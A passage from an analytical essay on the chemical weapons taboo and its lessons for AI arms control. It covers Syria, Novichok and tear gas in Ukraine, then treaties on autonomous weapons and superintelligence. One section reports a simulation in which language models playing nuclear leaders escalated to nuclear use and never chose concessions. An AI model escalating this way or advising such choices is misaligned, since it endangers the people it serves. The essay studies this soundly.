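Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, described what they found in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Since 2014 inspectors had identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and by March 2026 only seven were resolved. More than 100 places may have had some part in the chemical programme, and the inspectors had visited 20 of them. They had also collected tens of thousands of pages of documents. In a January 2026 report, they concluded that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder in a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people.

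Cooperation has not been entirely smooth. That same month, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone, reportedly sent to a scrapyard to be destroyed. The officials promised to investigate.

The OPCW's Executive Council nevertheless restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency,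 *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

### Did Syria strengthen the taboo?

In October 2013, when Syria had just joined the CWC, Price thought the taboo had held. He noted that both sides in the war denied using gas, that Syria had agreed to disarm, and that there was no "stampede of would-be violators" waiting to copy it. He contrasted this with torture, where many people believed that the Bush administration's conduct had made other governments more willing to use it. In his essay for the American Legion's magazine, Price added that the outcome had depended partly on Obama, and that events would have gone very differently if Obama had played down the attack as Reagan's officials had played down Iraq's.

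The later attacks damage this argument. Price had written that someone must uphold a norm when it is violated, "lest the violations become routine," and in Syria they nearly did for several years. Syria's accession to the CWC also turned out to be partly deceptive. But the regime kept up its denials until it fell, and most of the declared weapons were destroyed, which is more than anyone achieved with Iraq during its war with Iran.

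The political scientist Michelle Bentley argues that politicians invoke the taboo to serve their own aims, and that applying it in American policy on Syria made the crisis worse. The 2013 deal gives her some support. It required Assad's cooperation, so governments that had wanted him gone now needed him in place to hand over his weapons. Meanwhile, his forces killed far more people by other means than with chemical weapons.

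Price had already answered a version of this complaint. He pointed out that some 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not persuaded any country to intervene before the gas attacks, and argued that anyone who calls the attention to gas a distraction has to show that governments would otherwise have done more. That is a fair demand, though a hard one to meet. But it doesn't refute Bentley's criticism, because a policy can do harm even if the alternative was doing nothing. If the deal helped Assad survive, for instance, it may have led to more deaths.

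### Novichok and other poisonings

Novichok is a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s. In March 2018 someone used it in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who came into contact with the discarded poison, died. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity but did not say who had used it.

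Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats. In November 2019 the CWC's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the treaty's strictest controls. The following August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight. OPCW laboratories found that his samples contained a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list.

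Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison in 2024. Russia attributed his death to natural causes. In the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), the five governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The finding is theirs, not the OPCW's. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon under the CWC, whether it is natural or synthetic. The UK government says it has since imposed sanctions on directors and specialists at Russian research institutes.

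If these governments are right, neither the expulsions nor the new listing stopped Russia from poisoning people. But secret murders are a limited test of a taboo about how wars are fought. An assassin has reasons to hide any weapon, chemical or not, so Russia's denials are weaker evidence about the norm than Assad's were.

### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of breaking this ban and says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026).

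The OPCW has confirmed a small part of this. After three visits to Ukraine, its experts reported finding the tear gas CS in several battlefield samples. They did not say who had used it. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the secretariat as saying that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from." In 2018, members gave the OPCW the power to name perpetrators, but only in Syria.

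Ukraine investigated one incident itself, with technical help from the OPCW, and concluded that a Russian drone dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guards' post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. According to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), the OPCW found that the Ukrainians had handled the evidence to its standards, but that finding does not endorse their conclusion. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that his troops dropped at least seven such grenades on his orders. Russia denies using prohibited munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy dismissed the 79-page report as resting on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

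The evidence that Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is weaker. The United States has accused Russia of using it and imposed sanctions. The OPCW called the allegations "insufficiently substantiated" based on the information it had at the time (CBW Magazine, 2025).

Russia has suffered some consequences for all this, but they are small compared with the sanctions it already faced for the invasion. Britain sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander, and Russia has failed three times running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, as Ukraine's foreign minister pointed out in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. On 25 November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, which implies that the attacks were still going on.

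### Gas on a static front

Much of the fighting in Ukraine takes place around trenches and dugouts on a slow-moving front, somewhat as in 1915. According to Reuters, Western intelligence services found that Russian troops use gas to drive Ukrainians into the open and then shoot at them. This supports Devereaux's view that armies avoid gas when they can fight by rapid movement and find it useful when they can't. Drones may even have made gas more useful than he thought, because a drone crew can attack a single trench with one grenade, while he based his estimate on the tons of gas needed to affect a battlefield.

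Usefulness explains less well why the confirmed agent is tear gas. A nerve agent would kill soldiers who were slow to put on their masks, and Ukraine has no known chemical arsenal with which to retaliate. Devereaux could answer that nerve agents are not worth using when tear gas does all the Russians need and artillery and drones do the killing. The Russians may also fear that lethal gas would bring a much stronger Western response. That fear would be a form of deterrence, but it would work only because Western governments treat lethal gas as worse than the shells and missiles Russia already fires. The pattern resembles American practice in Vietnam, where the taboo did not prevent the use of tear gas but may have prevented the use of lethal gas.

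### Has the norm eroded?

The Carnegie Council essay argued in 2018 that the ban was weakening because great-power politics protected those who broke it. In Arms Control Wonk's *After WMD Use, Then What?* (2021), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon thought the norm remained strong, because chemical weapons had not proved militarily useful and using them still provoked revulsion and sanctions. His first reason looks weaker given the war in Ukraine, at least for tear gas.

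Governments' public statements support Krepon and Price better than armies' conduct does. In the 1960s, American officials openly defended the use of tear gas in Vietnam as humane. Russia could easily make the same argument about Ukraine, but instead it denies using tear gas there. Judged by these statements, the norm covers more than it did sixty years ago.

But a government risks little by denying that it used chemical weapons when nobody has the authority to check. In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used them in its civil war the year before, and Sudan denied it. Arias said the following March that the allegations were of serious concern, but that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more and could not act on its own initiative. Its members could vote to let it name perpetrators in Sudan or Ukraine, as they did for Syria. In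 November the 34 governments asked the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, but it had not done so by the end of that month.

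## The chemical ban as a model for AI

People who want to limit AI cite the chemical weapons ban as a precedent for three proposals. Some want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Others want governments to rule out particular uses of AI, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. A smaller group wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many of these advocates mention earlier weapons treaties only in passing. The history of chemical weapons supports some of their proposals much better than others.

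### The campaign against autonomous weapons

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories mentioned the chemical precedent but hardly argued for it. They noted that chemists had broadly supported the ban on chemical weapons, and said that AI researchers likewise did not want weapons to tarnish their field. They did not mention the chemical firms that promoted gas in the 1920s. A profession's distaste also does not explain why armies would give up a useful weapon.

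Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) offers a fuller argument for banning autonomous weapons and replies to 16 objections. The group thought these weapons would struggle to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier, because this can depend on reading someone's tone of voice or body language. It also feared that nobody would answer for unlawful killings, since a machine cannot intend a crime and its commander may have been unable to foresee one. Some critics proposed confining the weapons to places without civilians, such as deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch replied that defenders of cluster munitions had made similar promises, and that armies then used those munitions in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. It therefore wanted a ban before autonomous weapons entered arsenals, and it cited past disarmament treaties as evidence that one could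 work.

Some of these arguments depend on how well the machines perform, and AI has improved a great deal since 2016. A good enough weapon might identify targets better than a frightened soldier does. But the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person would still apply, and it is the part of the campaign that most resembles the taboo on gas. Most rules about weapons protect civilians, but people condemned gas even when armies used it on soldiers at the front, and campaigners also object to machines choosing to kill soldiers.

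The resemblance is limited because gas injures people in a distinctive way and an autonomous weapon need not. A drone's explosive does the same damage whether a person or a program picked the target, so a photograph of the victim cannot show what campaigners find abhorrent. Campaigners have also compared autonomous weapons to the atomic bomb. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they warned of an "Oppenheimer moment."

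### Military practice and the timing of a ban

Campaigners hope that governments will agree on a rule before armies make autonomous weapons routine. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, the political scientists Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that armies may set the rule themselves, without public debate. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what an organization considers proper and efficient ways to work. The procedures that armed forces settle on as they develop, test and use a weapon can come to define what everyone accepts as right.

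The phrase "meaningful human control," which many diplomats and campaigners use for what a treaty should protect, shows how this could happen. It might mean that an operator must deliberate over each target, or only that the operator has a few seconds to veto the machine's choice. Bode and Huelss expect practice to decide between such meanings. It is already unclear how much control humans have over some weapons. South Korea has used a sentry gun on its northern border that could in theory detect and fire on a person by itself, and Israel's Harop, a drone that destroys its target by crashing into it, can search for and attack targets autonomously. The public can also approve of a practice before its legality is settled. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters supported American drone strikes, though their legality was in dispute.

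Bode and Huelss point out that the comprehensive regulation and stigma of chemical weapons came only after their use in war. This is broadly right, although the Hague ban of 1899 predated the weapon. But routine use does not always prevent a ban. The use of gas was routine by 1918, and governments banned it seven years later. They had the advantage of acting in peacetime, before armies had reorganized around gas.

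Governments are negotiating while armies gain experience every month. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on why competitors fail to restrain themselves, describes how Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Ukraine alone expected to make 4.5 million in 2025. People still piloted most of these drones remotely, so the war has normalized drones more than it has normalized machines that choose whom to kill. A ban could still come before such machines become normal, but the aircraft, factories and trained crews would already be in place. According to Bode and Huelss, many existing weapons could arguably be made more autonomous with just a software update.

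If timing matters most, blinding lasers are a closer precedent than gas. Governments banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in war, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2016 China cited that protocol as a model for rules on autonomous weapons, but it did not define the weapons it meant.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW is also where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty, and the convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned beforehand that failure would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

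Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots gave its own count from halfway through the week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's text was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate," along with a heavily qualified sentence suggesting that any new instrument would mainly clarify or codify existing law. The majority kept making concessions through Friday night. At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions,"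 but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate." By half past three the draft contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," without settling whether it would be binding.

Løvold also holds the United States responsible for weakening the text alongside Russia. But it was Russia that refused "negotiate," so the United States never had to show whether it would have accepted the word. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives much the same account of the outcome. The agency reports that the talks will run for two more years and that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant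 achievement" but admitted that others might see the glass as half empty.

The great powers accepted a ban on gas at Washington in 1922 largely because they thought they would lose nothing by it. In 2026, Russia's delegates would not accept even the word for starting talks. They evidently thought they might lose something by a treaty, which makes it much harder to get an early promise that requires little sacrifice, like the one made in 1899.

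Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The major military powers would probably stay out at first, but the treaty could still influence them. The United States had not joined the Geneva Protocol by the Second World War, yet it did not use lethal gas in that war. However, it had other reasons not to use gas, and it may have fewer reasons to hold back from autonomous drones.

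### Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention

A treaty on AI could borrow methods from the CWC whether or not dangerous AI carries the same stigma as chemical weapons. The CWC defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that use.

The same approach could work for a ban on particular uses of AI. Image-recognition software might guide a delivery robot or a weapon, and a treaty could forbid the weapon without restricting the robot. Dasdan thinks military AI cannot be restricted separately from civilian AI because both use the same models, methods and hardware. Defining the ban by purpose partly answers this objection, since the chlorine in a bomb is also the same as the chlorine in a waterworks. It works less well for checking compliance. Inspectors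 can ask why a factory has a thousand tonnes of a chemical when its business needs ten, but someone with one copy of a program can easily make a thousand. Inspectors can, however, count computer chips.

The CWC supplements its definition with three lists of chemicals. The strictest covers substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and the loosest covers substances that industry makes on a large scale, such as phosgene. An AI treaty might instead list advanced chips, training runs above a certain amount of computation, or dangerous capabilities such as designing pathogens. These lists would need constant revision because, unlike the toxicity of a chemical, the capability developers can get from a given amount of computation increases each year as methods improve.

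Governments must also declare relevant chemical plants and stocks, and OPCW inspectors visit to check. For AI, governments could declare their large data centres and the chips inside them, and companies could report major training runs in advance. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a site's electricity use with what its owner had reported, though finding out what the chips were computing would be harder. The CWC also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No government demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, so an AI treaty could not rely on governments to use a similar power.

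The chemical industry fought the ban on gas in the 1920s but backed the CWC. By the 1990s chemical weapons were a negligible part of its business, and the treaty protected its ordinary trade. AI companies could support a ban on certain uses for similar reasons. But a ban on superintelligence would require several of them to give up the product they were founded to build.

### Red lines for particular uses

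In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Suggested examples included control over nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission. The organizers cited earlier treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, to show that hostile states can cooperate. These treaties show that such agreements are possible, but the organizers' argument includes no comparison of the conditions that produced them with those in AI.

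One limit on AI gained some official support in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader was known to want a computer making that decision, so they probably gave up little by promising this. The promise resembles the Hague declaration on gas in this respect, and Price's history suggests that later diplomats could still build on it.

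On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader appeal for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Such declarations can start a norm, but the ones on gas helped because they condemned a recognizable act. After the gas attack at Ypres, people could argue about whether Germany had broken its word. A government could claim that humans control its AI even if its officials approve whatever the system recommends, and critics would struggle to disprove it.

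A simulation gives one reason to want a clear line around nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then privately chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

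Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents built into the game escalated GPT-5.2's moves to it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models, though they treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold.

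The games lacked the pressures from deaths, voters and allies that did much to restrain Eisenhower and Dulles. The results also varied with the scenario. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The study is therefore weak evidence of how strong the taboo is among people. It suggests, however, that a model trained on a great deal of human writing about nuclear restraint can still fail to show that restraint reliably, which matters if governments use such models as advisers.

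### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement does not compare AI to chemical weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use precedents to argue for a prohibition in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the material they published alongside it.

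They believe that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, including the people who built it. They want an international treaty that monitors advanced chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and bans research into more powerful AI. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed. A draft treaty that accompanies the book draws on earlier arms control agreements, including the CWC, for its institutions and inspections.

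Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is nuclear war. Many people in the 1950s expected one, and it did not happen, partly because leaders on both sides knew that they would lose too. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments would restrain AI for the same reason once they understood the danger. This is a rationalist explanation, which does not depend on a taboo. If American and Chinese leaders both believed that the first superintelligence would kill them, they would have reason not to build it even if they did not consider it shameful. But leaders could see what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas they would have to accept the danger of superintelligence based on arguments that many AI developers reject.

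Dasdan accepts that the danger may be catastrophic but doubts that a treaty could hold. Dasdan's working paper compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the hardest case on every one, citing Price on the stigma attached to gas. Dasdan argues that chemical plants leave physical traces, while AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable" because people can copy models instantly and train them in secret. This is right about finished models but overstated for the largest training runs, which need buildings full of specialized chips.

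Dasdan also argues that AI's barriers to entry are low and falling. A leading model still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, however, which makes the barriers far higher than those for chemical weapons, which a Japanese cult made itself. The fall matters more than the present level, because those enforcing a ban might start by monitoring a few companies and end up having to monitor thousands.

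The objection about reputation is harder to answer. A government that makes nerve gas risks becoming a pariah, while one that leads in AI gains prestige and may see restraint as weakness. Price's work shows that such reputations can change, since the gas lobby's own publicity helped to turn people against gas. But the public could loathe gas weapons without loathing chemistry, because a gas attack is easy to tell apart from peaceful uses such as dye-making. Nobody knows how to mark the point where an admired AI system becomes a superintelligence, so it would be hard to direct a stigma at the right systems.

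Part of the comparison rests on doubtful history. Dasdan dates chemical arms control from 1925 to 1993 and concludes that diplomats had decades to act, but the first ban came before the weapons themselves, and the Washington treaty followed less than seven years after Ypres.

### Banning use and banning development

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, which made it easier to accept. Governments kept stocks of gas, which helped to enforce the ban because each side could threaten to retaliate. They did not outlaw the weapons themselves until almost seventy years later, when the great powers had little use for them.

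A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit using them against people but not building them. But evidence of a breach would be harder to find. Laboratories can identify sarin in a victim's blood or in soil, whereas an autonomous attack may leave the same debris as one that a human operator directed. The best proof would be in the weapon's records, which the attacker holds. Several existing weapons can also switch between autonomous and human-controlled modes, so an inspector who found one under human control could not tell how its crew would use it later.

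Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be dangerous once it exists, whatever its owners intend, so a ban on use alone would come too late. On their view, governments would have to start with a ban on development, which came last for chemical weapons, and impose it while the technology was at its most valuable. Governments also could not keep a stock of superintelligences to deter cheating.

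### Three bans on Legro's measures

Legro's measures give a rough way to compare the three bans. The ratings for gas cover the years between the world wars. Those for AI cover late 2026, when neither AI ban existed, so they measure the norms that campaigners have built so far.

| | Gas, 1925–39 | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Fairly high | Low | Low |
| Durability | Moderate | Low | Untested |
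| Concordance | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The gas ban was fairly specific because the Geneva Protocol forbade a recognizable kind of weapon in a few lines, although governments disagreed about tear gas. Negotiators on autonomous weapons do not share a definition. The United States has counted as autonomous any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while in 2017 Britain reserved the term for systems that understand "higher-level intent," which excludes almost everything armies now have. A superintelligence ban could set an exact limit on chips, but that limit would be a guess about where the danger begins.

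The gas norm survived massive violation in the First World War, and Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia damaged it but did not destroy it. Campaigners have demanded rules on autonomous weapons since 2013, but armies have moved towards more autonomy in the meantime. Governments strengthened the rules on gas after people broke them, as they did with the CWC after Iraq's attacks. The norm against superintelligence has not been tested, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be left to respond to the first serious breach.

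Support for the gas ban was wide, but two major powers, the United States and Japan, had not ratified it by 1939. The situation with autonomous weapons is similar. In November 2017 Bode and Huelss counted 22 countries in favour of a ban, and nine years later 98 supported a binding instrument, which might be less than a ban. Russia and the United States remain opposed or reluctant. Calls to prohibit superintelligence have come mainly from scientists, campaigners and public figures, and Burnham's appeal for human control does not include a prohibition.

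Legro himself found that such ratings predict restraint poorly, and that a military's idea of how to fight mattered more. By that test, the ban on gas had an advantage that neither AI proposal shares, because the British and German armies of 1939 had little wish to use gas. Armed forces are now buying drones in enormous numbers and learning to fight with them, and the leading AI companies are competing to build the most capable systems they can.
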